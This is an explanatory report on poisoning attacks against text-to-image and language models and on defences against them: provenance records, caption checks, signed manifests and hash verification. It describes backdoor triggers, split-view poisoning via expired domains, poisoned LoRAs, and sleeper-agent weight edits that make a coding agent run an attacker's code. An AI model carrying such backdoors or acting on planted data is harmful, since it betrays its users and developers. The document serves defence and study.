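# Data provenance, caption checks and anomaly monitoring as defences against poisoned training data

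## How poisoned pairs enter an image generator's training data

A text-to-image model is a neural network that generates a picture from a written description. It learns from image-caption pairs, usually hundreds of millions, many of them from web pages that the model's developer neither owns nor reads. Data poisoning means deliberately planting or altering training items so that the finished model does something its developer did not intend, such as drawing cats when a user asks for dogs or adding a company's logo to every poster. The planted items are called poison samples.

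*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reported that 500 to 1,000 mislabelled pairs could ruin an image generator's ability to produce pictures of dogs. Earlier research on poisoning dealt mostly with classifiers, networks that sort inputs into fixed categories. According to the paper, an attacker had to poison 5% or more of a classifier's training data to plant hidden triggers, and 20% to cause general disruption. Image generators had seemed safe because 5% of a billion pairs is fifty million.

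### From a blog to a trained model

Suppose a woman keeps a blog about her terrier, Biscuit. She posts a photograph of him on a beach with the alt text "our dog Biscuit at the beach". Alt text is the description that a browser shows if the image fails to load. A crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies what it finds, reaches the blog.

This is the easiest way in for an outsider. The blogger fully controls both the picture and its alt text, and so would an attacker with his own blog. An attacker may not even need a blog. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studied public comment sections as a way to get text into web-crawled data, and introduced an analysis, HalfLife, to estimate how much of that text survives crawling and curation. The paper is about language models, but a forum that accepts image uploads would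 offer much the same access.

Large open collections such as LAION-5B publish an index of images rather than the images themselves. Each row holds an image's web address and its alt text. Developers download the files later, sometimes years later, from whatever server is then at each address, so an attacker can buy a lapsed domain and swap the file. *Mage-Flow* (2026), the technical report on a 4-billion-parameter image model, describes starting with roughly 10 billion raw pairs from open datasets. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) lists professional photography platforms and in-house collections as sources alongside crawled pages.

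Filtering comes next. *Mage-Flow* describes training in stages of rising resolution, each with a minimum score for attractiveness, as rated by a model. The minimum is 4.5 in the first stage, then 5.5, then 6.0, and 6.5 for the final fine-tuning. If Biscuit's photograph scores 5.8 and is large enough, it qualifies for the first two stages but not the later ones. The pipeline also keeps only one of any group of near-identical images, so an attacker gains very little by posting the same picture 500 times. About 1.3 billion pairs remain after filtering.

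Filters of this kind were built to remove bad pictures, so they can miss a poison sample whose picture is good. *Lens* (2026), a report on another image model, describes nine cleaning steps that leave 800 million images. The steps remove broken files, blur, watermarks, poor exposure, near-duplicates and so on, but none compares an image with its caption. Other developers do make that comparison. For *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), whose web-scale portion holds about 326 million pairs, developers used a large vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and writes text) to remove captions that did not fit. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes a similar check in the Qwen-Image pipeline, which uses CLIP or SigLIP. These are networks that turn an image or a text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar items lie close together.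 The embedding of Biscuit's photograph should be close to that of "a dog on a beach" and far from that of "a teapot".

The photograph then gets new captions. *Lens* calls web alt text "often short, underspecified, and sometimes incorrect", and machine-written replacements are now common. In the *Mage-Flow* pipeline, a vision-language model writes training captions for each image at four levels of detail, from a bare phrase to an account of the lighting and viewpoint. This discards the blogger's own words, including Biscuit's name. It would also discard an attacker's false alt text, so recaptioning matters a good deal for security even though developers adopted it for quality. An attacker can still try to fool the captioning model through the image itself.

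Training turns the pair into a change in the model's weights. *Mage-Flow* compresses the image into a list of numbers $z$, mixes in random noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t = (1-t)z + t\epsilon$, and has the model predict, from the noisy version and the caption $\tau$, the direction back to the clean image. The quantity to minimise is

$$\|v_\theta(z_t, t, \tau) - (z - \epsilon)\|^2,$$

averaged over images, noise and noise levels $t$. The formula has no term for whether the caption is true. A cat with the caption "dog" pulls the weights just as an honest pair does, and what the model ends up drawing for "dog" depends on how all those pulls add up.

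The last step is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, higher-quality set (150 million pairs for *Mage-Flow*). Developers also train older models further on new data; Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 each continued from an earlier version. After release, users also fine-tune the model, and many share the result as a LoRA, a small file of weight changes that loads on top of a base model. *Customization under Fire* (2026), a study of poisoned add-ons, imitated each of seven popular LoRAs from the sharing site Civitai using 30 synthetic pairs and the showcase images from that LoRA's page. An outsider who gets people to load a poisoned LoRA bypasses every check on the base model's training data.

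### What the poison looks like, and who wants it there

Dirty-label poison pairs an image with a plainly wrong caption, such as a photograph of a cat with the alt text "a dog running in snow". The aim is to make the model lose the meaning of a word or associate the word with something else. In one test case, Shan and colleagues redirected "sport car" to "Tesla", a kind of attack that could be used commercially.

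In clean-label poisoning, the caption looks right to a person. The harm may be in the pixels, as in Nightshade's optimised images, where a picture that still looks like a dog is represented as a cat inside the model. It may also come from a pattern across many items. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (2024) describes an attack that splits a copyrighted picture into its visual elements, four or five on average, and puts each one in a new scene with a truthful caption. No single poison image is close enough to the original to count as a copy. A prompt that names all the elements then makes the trained model reproduce the original, giving the attacker evidence for a copyright claim.

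A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) showed that an ordinary word such as "cool" can be the trigger in models that generate both text and images. A poison pair might show a bus shelter whose poster carries a pear logo, with a caption that mentions a cool poster but not the logo. Poisoning 1% of the training samples gave an average success rate of 63.1% on the model JanusPro. The attacker wants to insert advertising or political symbols (the other test symbols were the anarchy sign and the rainbow flag) without anyone noticing, so the model has to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. "Backdoor" describes the effect on the model, so the samples that plant one can be dirty-label or clean-label.

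Some artists poison their images because they want their work left out of training. They can also use opt-out lists and the robots.txt file, which lists the pages crawlers should avoid, but a developer can ignore both. Shan and colleagues released Nightshade as a free application for this purpose and counted 250,000 downloads in the first five days. They also point out that a developer who detects and removes the altered images has done what the artist asked. An auditor who flags a batch from a portfolio site may therefore have found a refusal of consent, in which case discarding the batch serves both the artist and the developer.

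### Why a few hundred can be enough

An image generator may train on a billion images, but most concepts appear in only a small fraction of them. Shan and colleagues call this concept sparsity. They define a concept as a word or phrase together with the training pairs from which the model learns its meaning. They counted nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million pairs, and found that more than 92% of concepts each appeared with under 0.04% of the images, or fewer than 240,000. Including semantically related words, such as "puppy" for "dog", raised the counts, but more than 92% of concepts were still each linked to less than 0.2% of the data.

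They then tested plain dirty-label poison on 121 concepts. One model was trained from scratch on a million pairs, with an average of 2,260 clean pairs related to each concept. Human raters judged the attack successful 82% of the time with 500 poison samples added and 98% of the time with 1,000. Those 500 samples were only about 0.05% of the whole training set, but they were nearly one in five of the pairs related to the concept, which is roughly the share that the older work on classifiers would have suggested.

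The other three models, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, had originally been trained on an average of 986,000 pairs per concept. The poison was added in a later update of 100,000 new pairs, where 750 poison samples gave 85% success and 1,000 gave over 90%. At the paper's figure of 0.1% for "dog", such an update would contain about 100 clean dog pairs, so 1,000 poison samples would outnumber them about ten to one. The result mainly shows how vulnerable a model is during a small update. It is weaker evidence about the effect of planting 1,000 bad pairs among 1.3 billion.

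For training from scratch there is a rough rule. Shan and colleagues found that the poison needed for 90% success grew in proportion to the clean data on the concept, and came to about 2% of it with their optimised images. Applied to the LAION-Aesthetic counts, that gives:

| Concept | Pairs with the word | Pairs with it or related words | 2% of the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| night | 1,320,000 | 10,140,000 | 203,000 |
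| dragon | 294,000 | 624,000 | 12,500 |
| fantasy | 240,000 | 282,000 | 5,600 |
| alien | 52,000 | 72,000 | 1,400 |

The last column extrapolates from a model trained on one million pairs to a dataset 600 times as large, so its figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. They suggest that attacking a rare word, such as an artist's name or a small brand, takes far fewer poisoned pairs than attacking a common one. Better curation has not removed the problem. *Mage-Flow* reports that its concept distribution "remains long-tailed" even after its developers added data for rare concepts.

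### The 250-document result, and whether it carries over

In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published a finding about language models that people now often cite as a finding about AI in general. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

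In these runs, a very simple backdoor made the model write gibberish when a trigger string appeared. In smaller experiments, a model switched from English to German, or complied with harmful requests after poisoned fine-tuning, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their percentage. But Souly and colleagues describe their selection as "a narrow subset of backdoors", and they did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product.

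A follow-up suggests that harder behaviours take more poison to implant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a command-line assistant download and run an attacker's script, and put the model through clean post-training after the poisoning. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, a 4-billion-parameter model did so at least once in 32 tries on only 1.4% of prompts. Two hundred times as much poison raised that to 20% in a comparable run. With the larger amount of poison and an everyday file path as the trigger, the rate averaged 92.7%.

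For image generators, the closest evidence suggests that the number of poisoned images needed rises with the amount of clean data, rather than staying constant as it does for text backdoors. *Nightshade*'s 2% rule supports this, as does an experiment in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*. When the poison was held at an average of 118 images while the clean fine-tuning set grew from 5,000 to 60,000, the share of outputs that reproduced the target picture fell from 25.17% to 1.13%. A likely reason for the difference is that ordinary text never contains the gibberish trigger, so training on clean text does not weaken the backdoor, whereas every correctly captioned photograph of a dog counteracts a falsely captioned one. If that is right, an image backdoor with a nonsense trigger could behave like the text ones, but neither image experiment tested that.

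CLIP is more closely related to image generators and is often used to filter their training data. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) found that the success of attacks on single images levelled off at 35 poison samples per target, and interpreted its results as a sign that the quantity of poison drives success. But its scaling test increased the amount of poison along with the dataset, so it doesn't show whether a fixed number of samples would be enough as the dataset grows.

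### Attempts outside the laboratory

Downloads of Nightshade are the clearest sign that people are putting altered images on the web, but the download count does not show how many of these images were posted or how many reached a training set.

The better-known campaigns of 2026 aim at language models. Poison Fountain, which began in January, gives website owners links to hide in their pages, and crawlers that follow them collect an endless supply of buggy code. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quoted the project's stated wish on its website "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" and reported a source within the project as saying that its members work for major US AI companies. The number of participating sites is unknown, but there is at least some uptake, as a plugin called *Discourse Poison Fountain* serves the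 material from forums running Discourse. By default, the plugin adds the poisoned pages to the forum's robots.txt exclusions, so only crawlers that ignore the file collect them.

AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group, r/poison, that reached 46,000 followers between January and August. Coordinated posting of this kind once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state, falsely, that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can draw on pages fetched when the question is asked, so this doesn't show that the posts entered training data. None of these accounts documents a released image generator that draws the wrong thing because of planted pairs. The laboratory results show that such an attack is feasible, and a developer who found a case would have little reason to announce it.

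### Measuring a check

Suppose ten pairs have the caption "dog", and four are poisoned and six are clean. A check removes three of the poisoned pairs and two of the clean ones. Its recall, the share of poisoned pairs it removes, is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Its false positive rate (FPR), the share of clean pairs it removes, is 2 out of 6, or 33%. Its precision, the share of removed pairs that were poisoned, is 3 out of 5, or 60%.

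Precision depends heavily on how rare the poison is. Suppose 1,000 of 1.3 billion pairs are poisoned, and a much better check has 75% recall and a 1% false positive rate (FPR). It removes 750 poison samples and 13 million honest pairs, so its precision is about 0.006%. Precision measured on a test set with a high share of poison samples therefore poorly predicts precision in a real pipeline.

Developers can apply three controls to the data before training, in this order. A provenance record stores where each item came from and every change made to it, so that a developer can reject a swapped file or trace a bad batch to its source. A caption check compares each image with its text and removes or rewrites pairs that do not match. Anomaly monitoring searches embeddings across the whole dataset for clusters that clean data would not form.

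## Recording where each item came from

Provenance records help a team find every affected item after someone learns, for example, that a website changed owners in June or that a captioning model was faulty. On their own, the records reveal little poisoned data.

### What goes into a record

Here is a record for the photograph of Biscuit on the beach, with invented values:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
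| Item number | 0007-4412 |
| Image address | biscuitblog.example/beach.jpg |
| Page address | biscuitblog.example/summer |
| Fetch time | 14 March 2026, 09:12 UTC |
| Domain owner | Private |
| Domain registration date | 2 May 2017 |
| Uploader | Blog owner (site has one author) |
| Hash of the raw file | 9f2c…e41b |
| Web caption and its source | "our dog Biscuit at the beach", from alt text |
| Training caption | "a small brown terrier on wet sand" |
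| Captioning model | Name, version 2.1, hash of weights, prompt number 6 |
| Transformations | Resize from 4032×3024 to 1024×768 on 15 March; new hash 41d0…77aa |
| Other copies | 0019-0083 (pet forum), 0022-5106 (wallpaper site) |
| Dataset versions | April 2026, July 2026 |
| Camera credential | None |

The fetch time matters because one address can serve different files on different days. If a domain went to a new owner on 1 June, the team can keep what its crawler fetched in May and set aside everything fetched after the change. The team can also use registration dates to do a quick check on old indexes. LAION-5B came out in 2022, so if a domain in it shows a 2025 registration date, the earlier registration probably lapsed and a stranger may own the address. This check misses domains that changed hands without lapsing, because they keep their old registration date.

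The domain is enough to identify the source of an item from a personal blog, but on a forum or photo-sharing site, thousands of people post under one domain and only the uploader field tells them apart.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any byte of the file changes. The record needs one hash for the raw download and another for each altered version, since even a slight resize changes the hash. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, advises storing every permanent resize, crop or flip as a new entry that documents the change. Random crops that the training code makes and discards don't need their own entries.

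Provenance records need little storage compared with the images they describe. At a kilobyte each, records for the 10 billion raw pairs that *Mage-Flow* started from would fill 10 terabytes, while the images, at 100 kilobytes each, would fill 1,000 terabytes.

### Keeping records through merging, deduplication and recaptioning

When a team merges two datasets, the same picture often appears in both with different provenance records. It is safest to keep both records and link them to a single copy of the file through its hash.

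Deduplication is riskier. Suppose the pipeline finds Biscuit's photograph on the blog, on a pet forum and on a wallpaper site, and keeps the wallpaper site's copy because it is the largest. If the pipeline also deletes the other two records, a later search for everything from the blog will miss the picture, although it is in the training set. And if the wallpaper site turns out to be bad, nobody will know that a good copy existed elsewhere. So the pipeline must keep the records of discarded copies, each with a pointer to the copy it kept.

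When a team recaptions an image, it should keep the old alt text in its records. The model no longer trains on that text, but it is still useful as evidence. For example, two hundred cat pictures with the alt text "dog", all from sites that appeared in the same week, look like a poisoning campaign. The team should also record how each new caption was made, including the captioning model's exact version and the prompt. If version 2.1 later proves to have miscaptioned a brand of car, the team can recaption only the images that version 2.1 handled.

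Suppose the team learns in August that one account on a photo-sharing site has been posting mislabelled pictures. A search on the uploader field returns 640 images, 25 of which are in the training set only as copies from other sites. The transformation entries identify the resized files made from these images. The version field shows that the images went into the April and July datasets but not January's. The team can now exclude the files from the next version, and it knows which models trained on the images and may need retraining.

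It helps to keep a deleted image's hash and the reason for its removal, so that the next crawl doesn't bring the identical file back.

### Signed manifests and fixed versions

An attacker or a careless employee could change the records too. A manifest guards against this. It is a list of every item in one version of a dataset, with the hash of each item's image, caption and record. If $h_1, \dots, h_n$ are those hashes and $H$ is the hash function, then

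$$M = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, h_n)$$

is a fingerprint of the whole version, where $\|$ means writing one hash after another. Changing one pixel of one image changes its hash and therefore $M$. With the common 32-byte hashes, the list for 1.3 billion items takes up about 42 gigabytes.

The publisher then signs $M$ with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key approved exactly this list. It is not evidence that the items are good, because a publisher who unknowingly collected poison samples would sign them along with everything else.

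Pinning means specifying one fingerprint in a training run's settings, instead of "the latest version", so that the run won't start on data with a different fingerprint. The NSA guidance similarly recommends checking the database's certificate whenever a training run opens it, and aborting the training and auditing the database if the check fails. It also recommends that whoever revises the data sign the revision, and that the database be an append-only ledger, where people can add entries but can't alter old ones.

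A pinned version also preserves mistakes and vandalism that the source later removes. Wikipedia publishes snapshots twice a month at known times, so a vandal can time an edit so that the snapshot captures it before volunteers reverse it. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way.

Signatures also depend on whoever runs the signing service. Sigstore is a free service that many software projects use to sign their releases. *No, not RSA-2048*, by the security company Chainguard, describes a flaw the company found in Sigstore that let an attacker turn a single stolen login token into permanent signing access. With that access, an attacker could have signed a false manifest that passed every check.

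### Credentials from the camera

Some cameras sign a picture when they take it. The main standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The camera or editing program attaches a signed record, which C2PA calls a manifest, to the image. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes the record as tying an identifier for the image to a declared history, an issuer and a set of assertions, such as when and how the picture was made.

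If the system works as intended, a valid credential shows that the named signer signed the file and that nobody has altered the protected content or the assertions since. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) states, "Validated provenance does not prove content is true." A signature also cannot reveal an edit that nobody recorded.

A more basic gap for training data is that the signature covers the image file but not the alt text, which is part of the surrounding web page. An attacker can photograph a cat with a certified camera and post the unaltered file with the alt text "a dog running in snow", and the credential will still be valid. C2PA therefore offers almost no protection against plain dirty-label poison. It could do more against pictures altered after capture, because changing protected pixels breaks the signature. But the attacker can delete the credential, and so many legitimate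 pictures lack one that a developer can't reject every image without it.

Credentials can also be lost by accident, because a screenshot or a conversion to another format can strip the manifest. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), any re-encoding breaks the match between manifest and file, even if the picture looks the same. A pipeline therefore has to check the credential on the raw download, before resizing the image, and save the result of the check.

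The best-documented failure involves Nikon, which released firmware on 27 August 2025 that added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode that let him get it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon suspended the service and told users in September that it would invalidate every certificate issued up to then. Online tools still accepted the pictures because they didn't check by default whether a certificate was still valid. When Horshack forced the check, his pictures failed it.

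Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, date the revocation to November 2025. They found that months later, Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature on a picture from this exploit as valid, while another approved tool reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. For privacy reasons, the standard lets conforming tools skip revocation checks.

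Their analysis turned up several other weaknesses in versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard:

- An attacker can replace a picture's timestamp without detection.
- The standard lets a signer leave parts of a file unprotected. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left out the location data, and the team inserted a false location without breaking the signature.
- Credentials can expire. A picture from a pilot programme by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

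Version 2.3 adopted some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns. One of the paper's authors works at the NSA, which a year earlier had recommended content credentials for tracking training data.

C2PA credentials continued to fail in 2026. In August the security researcher Buchanan presented an AI-generated picture with a valid credential from Google's Pixel Camera app, which has the highest security rating in C2PA's certification programme (*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, 2026). The signing key never left the phone's secure chip, but a compromised phone could use the chip to sign anything. In October Buchanan published a file whose valid signature and timestamp covered none of its contents (*How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, 2026). None of the verification tools Buchanan could find flagged it.

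Manufacturers are trying to make forgery harder. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes Apple's Reference Image mode, which works outside C2PA and signs the pixel data at the sensor. Developers objected that a person can still photograph a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks whether the subject was three-dimensional, which should detect a photographed screen. Neither system would detect a false caption on a real photograph.

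An entry of "C2PA: valid" in a provenance record is too vague to rely on. It should also give the date of the check, the tool and its version, whether the tool checked if the signing certificate had been revoked, and which parts of the file the signature did not cover.

### What the law requires and what agencies advise

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The rule has applied since 2 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. Providers must use a template that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". The Code of Practice, published in the same month as the template, is voluntary, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission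 Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary is meant to make training data more transparent and to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. Tracing poisoned data requires much finer detail. A provider could probably publish an acceptable summary without keeping a hash or fetch time for any single image, so an auditor who wants to know whether a bad batch is traceable has to ask for the item-level records.

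The American documents are advisory. Besides the measures above, the NSA guidance tells organisations to sign a dataset when they take it in and to consider requiring suppliers to formally certify that it contains no data known to be compromised. A supplier could honestly certify a dataset that contains poison nobody has found. The agencies call filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor".

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), makes similar recommendations in AI 100-2, its catalogue of attacks and defences. It says that dataset publishers should post hashes and downloaders should verify them. For targeted poisoning, which it calls "notoriously challenging to defend against", it suggests access controls, data cleaning and proof of a dataset's origin and integrity. NIST describes the document as voluntary guidance.

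### Records for models and plug-ins

A training pipeline also uses models that other people made. A captioning model writes the text, and a team often starts from someone else's base checkpoint (a saved set of model weights). Users then add plug-ins such as LoRAs. Each of these needs its own record of the publisher, the download address and date, a hash of the weights, the models it was built from, and whatever the publisher discloses about its training data.

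The captioning model needs particular care because recaptioning gives it control over nearly every caption. If it were poisoned to caption some images of cats as "dog", it could produce more false pairs in a day than an outsider could plant in a year, even though all the images came from legitimate websites.

The problem with plug-ins is how they spread. *Customization under Fire* cites a figure of 868,069 LoRAs trained on Civitai in a month. Users choose among them by preview pictures and ratings, then merge several and upload the result as a new plug-in. The paper tested two kinds of poisoned LoRA, one that ties everyday words to propaganda or promotion and one that produces harmful pictures only when a user enters a secret key. Both succeeded almost every time on Civitai and a second site, Liblib, and neither site detected them. The sites check preview pictures and text but have no tools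 for finding malicious behaviour in the weights.

The poison also survived more than five rounds of merging with other plug-ins. Each merge produces a file with a new hash, so a blocklist of known bad files would miss every descendant. A team can trace these descendants only if the record lists each plug-in's parents, which an anonymous uploader may not know or disclose. It is safer to treat a plug-in with unknown parents as untrusted and to keep pictures made with it out of the next training set.

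Two Microsoft publications from November 2026 extend the concern to later stages of training, though both deal with AI agents rather than image generators. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and checkpoints in post-training can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. For an image team, the equivalent risk is a fine-tuning set or checkpoint from a sharing site. Fine-tuning sets are small, so a few bad items make up a larger share. A team that has carefully screened a billion web images may also give a ready-made set of 50,000 much less scrutiny.

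Records of the data aren't enough, because a model trained on clean data could still have a backdoor. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reported that Microsoft researchers planted one by changing a model's weights directly, without retraining, using a technique called Lazarus. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) puts the number of neurons edited at fewer than ten. The researchers also found that frontier AI agents could spot the unusual edits. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reported that Microsoft had not seen the technique in real attacks.

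Hashing and signing weights doesn't seem specific to language, so an image team should do it as soon as training ends and check the weights before each use. This catches tampering with the team's own model, but not edits made to a downloaded checkpoint before publication, since the publisher's hash will match the edited file. NIST notes that backdoors in pre-trained models can persist through further fine-tuning, and advises treating models as untrusted components and limiting the damage their output can do.

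### Poison from a trusted source

An item can be poisoned even if the record of where it came from is complete and accurate. The owner of a ten-year-old website may decide to serve bad data to crawlers, as Poison Fountain invites website owners to do. An artist who runs her portfolio through Nightshade posts it under her own name, on her own domain, with a truthful caption. Someone may sell or lose control of an old account with a good reputation. A picture on a respected newspaper's site may have come from a reader's comment, in which case the domain's reputation means very little.

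The NSA guidance calls judgements about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient" and suggests trusting an image-caption pair only when it appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to poison many sites at once. Deduplication usually destroys the information needed to apply this rule, which is another reason to keep records of discarded copies. The rule also assumes that the sites are independent, which may be false because one person can own many domains.

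The larger drawback of the many-websites rule is that it would exclude most original photographs, because they appear in only one place. It would have excluded Biscuit's photograph if nobody had copied it, while easily admitting stock pictures and memes. The rule might also make rare concepts easier to attack. Shan and colleagues roughly estimate that an attack on "alien" would take about 1,400 poison samples. If the rule discarded nine in ten of the clean pairs, that number would fall to about 140, though the attacker would have to place each sample on many sites.

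## Checking that a downloaded file is the one that was indexed

Publishers of collections like LAION-5B release only addresses and captions partly because the images take up so much space. DataComp, the data-curation competition that distributes a collection of 12.8 billion pairs called CommonPool, puts the index at 3 terabytes and the images at 450. *Theia* (2026) gives both copyright and bandwidth as reasons why Incidents1M, a collection of disaster photographs, comes as a list of addresses. Releasing a list can also let publishers disclaim some responsibility for the pictures. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B. One of the collection's developers replied that the hosting website was responsible, because the curators "are not hosting any of these images".

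The file at an address can change between indexing and download. If Biscuit's owner stops paying for her blog's domain, anyone can register it and put a photograph of a cat at the old address of beach.jpg. A team that downloads the dataset after that gets the cat photograph with the caption "our dog Biscuit at the beach" from the index. Security researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's publisher and the later downloader see different files at the same address.

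The new owner controls the picture but not the caption, which the publisher has already copied into the index. He therefore needs domains whose captions already contain the word he wants to attack. He also needs the pipeline to keep those captions, because a captioning model would describe the cat instead.

### What an expired domain is worth

The researchers who named the attack in 2023 checked ten popular datasets for domains that had expired and were for sale at ordinary prices. They left out domains that squatters were holding for resale. These are some of their figures:

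| Dataset | Images | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| Conceptual Captions | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
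| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |

At July 2023 prices, $60 a year bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,800 images. Few of these would help an attack on any one concept. If their captions resembled the LAION-Aesthetic captions that Shan and colleagues counted, about 90 would contain the word "night" and about four the word "alien". An attacker could get more relevant images by choosing sites on a suitable theme or targeting a more common word. Researchers found ten object names that each appeared in at least 1,000 captions on cheap domains.

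On the day COYO-700M came out, about 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that could be bought for under $1,000 in total. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, long enough for some registrations to lapse.

An attacker can exploit an expired domain only if people still download the dataset. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset, logged incoming requests, and answered each request for an image with "not found". They counted a download only when a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's files on those domains, including at least one from each domain, and when at least half of its requests to those domains were for such files. By this strict definition, they saw more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

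They also tested how swapped images affect a model by altering their own copy of LAION-400M and training a CLIP model on it. For each of ten words, such as "apple", they took 1,000 rows with that word in the caption and replaced all the images with one unrelated picture. For six of the ten words, the model classified the unrelated picture as the object in the captions. In the same training run, they paired ten harmless pictures with captions that the index marked as unsafe, and Stable Diffusion's safety filter then flagged nine of them. Each attack used about 0.00025% of the dataset.

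The experiment is weaker evidence about image generators because it used CLIP and relied on 1,000 copies of one picture. The deduplication step in a pipeline like *Mage-Flow*'s would reduce those copies to one, so an attacker would need 1,000 different pictures. But many pipelines also use CLIP to score captions and filter images, so a poisoned CLIP model could weaken the later checks.

The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. They looked for domains that had changed hands and whose images had also changed. In Conceptual Captions, where they had the original files, one domain with more than ten images met both conditions, and it returned an advertisement for every request. Exact file comparison added two more, but in both cases the owner had only let the registration lapse and re-encoded the images. In LAION-400M, they had only embeddings to compare and found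 nothing malicious in a sample of a few thousand domains.

Those domain counts date from 2022 and 2023, and later audits have measured dead links instead. Hong and colleagues downloaded a 12.8-million-pair sample of CommonPool in April 2025 and found that 21.4% of the addresses failed, although all of them had worked in March 2023. Of the 2.7 million failures, 1.5 million, or 12% of the sample, were on sites where nothing loaded. That figure is a poor estimate of how many domains are for sale, because some of those sites were refusing the crawler and the largest had put up a login page. It also misses any lapsed domain whose new owner already serves files.

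Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, reaching 9.8 million of the same 12.8 million images, or 77%. They also found that the 50 largest domains supply about 45% of the English pairs. These include Pinterest's image servers, whose domain is unlikely to lapse, so most of the risk from expired domains probably lies with small sites like Biscuit's blog.

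### Comparing hashes, and what it costs

The defence uses the cryptographic hash from the provenance record:

1. When the publisher builds the index, it downloads each image $x_i$, computes a hash $h_i = H(x_i)$ with a function such as SHA-256, and publishes $h_i$ next to the address and caption.
2. A team that downloads the dataset later gets a file $x_i'$ from the same address and computes $H(x_i')$ before resizing or converting it.
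3. If $H(x_i') = h_i$, the team keeps the file. If not, it discards the file.

Checking an image's SHA-256 hash completely stops split-view poisoning if the hash was recorded before the attack, because nobody can feasibly make a different picture with the same hash. If a publisher adds hashes to an old dataset by downloading the files again, it may record the hash of a file that an attacker has already swapped.

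Strict hash checks also reject harmless changes, and websites often compress images further, crop them, or upload sharper versions. Researchers who had the original 2018 files of Conceptual Captions downloaded the same addresses again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Strict checking would therefore discard the other 1.8 million, about 62% of the images still available, and leave a third of the original dataset.

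Documents may be somewhat more likely than images to stay unchanged. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a collection of text from German academic websites, reports an attempt in August 2026 to download a sample of its sources again. About 40% of the PDFs were still available, and 56% of those were identical to the archived files, compared with 38% for the Conceptual Captions images. Websites rarely re-encode PDFs, which may explain the difference.

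Losses are worse for datasets whose items contain several images. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes dropping a document from OBELICS, a collection of web pages with text and pictures, if any of its images failed to download. Only half of the documents met that rule in June 2024. If each image also had a 38% chance of matching its hash, independently of the others, both images in a two-image document would match 14% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because pictures on one page often come from the same server and change together.

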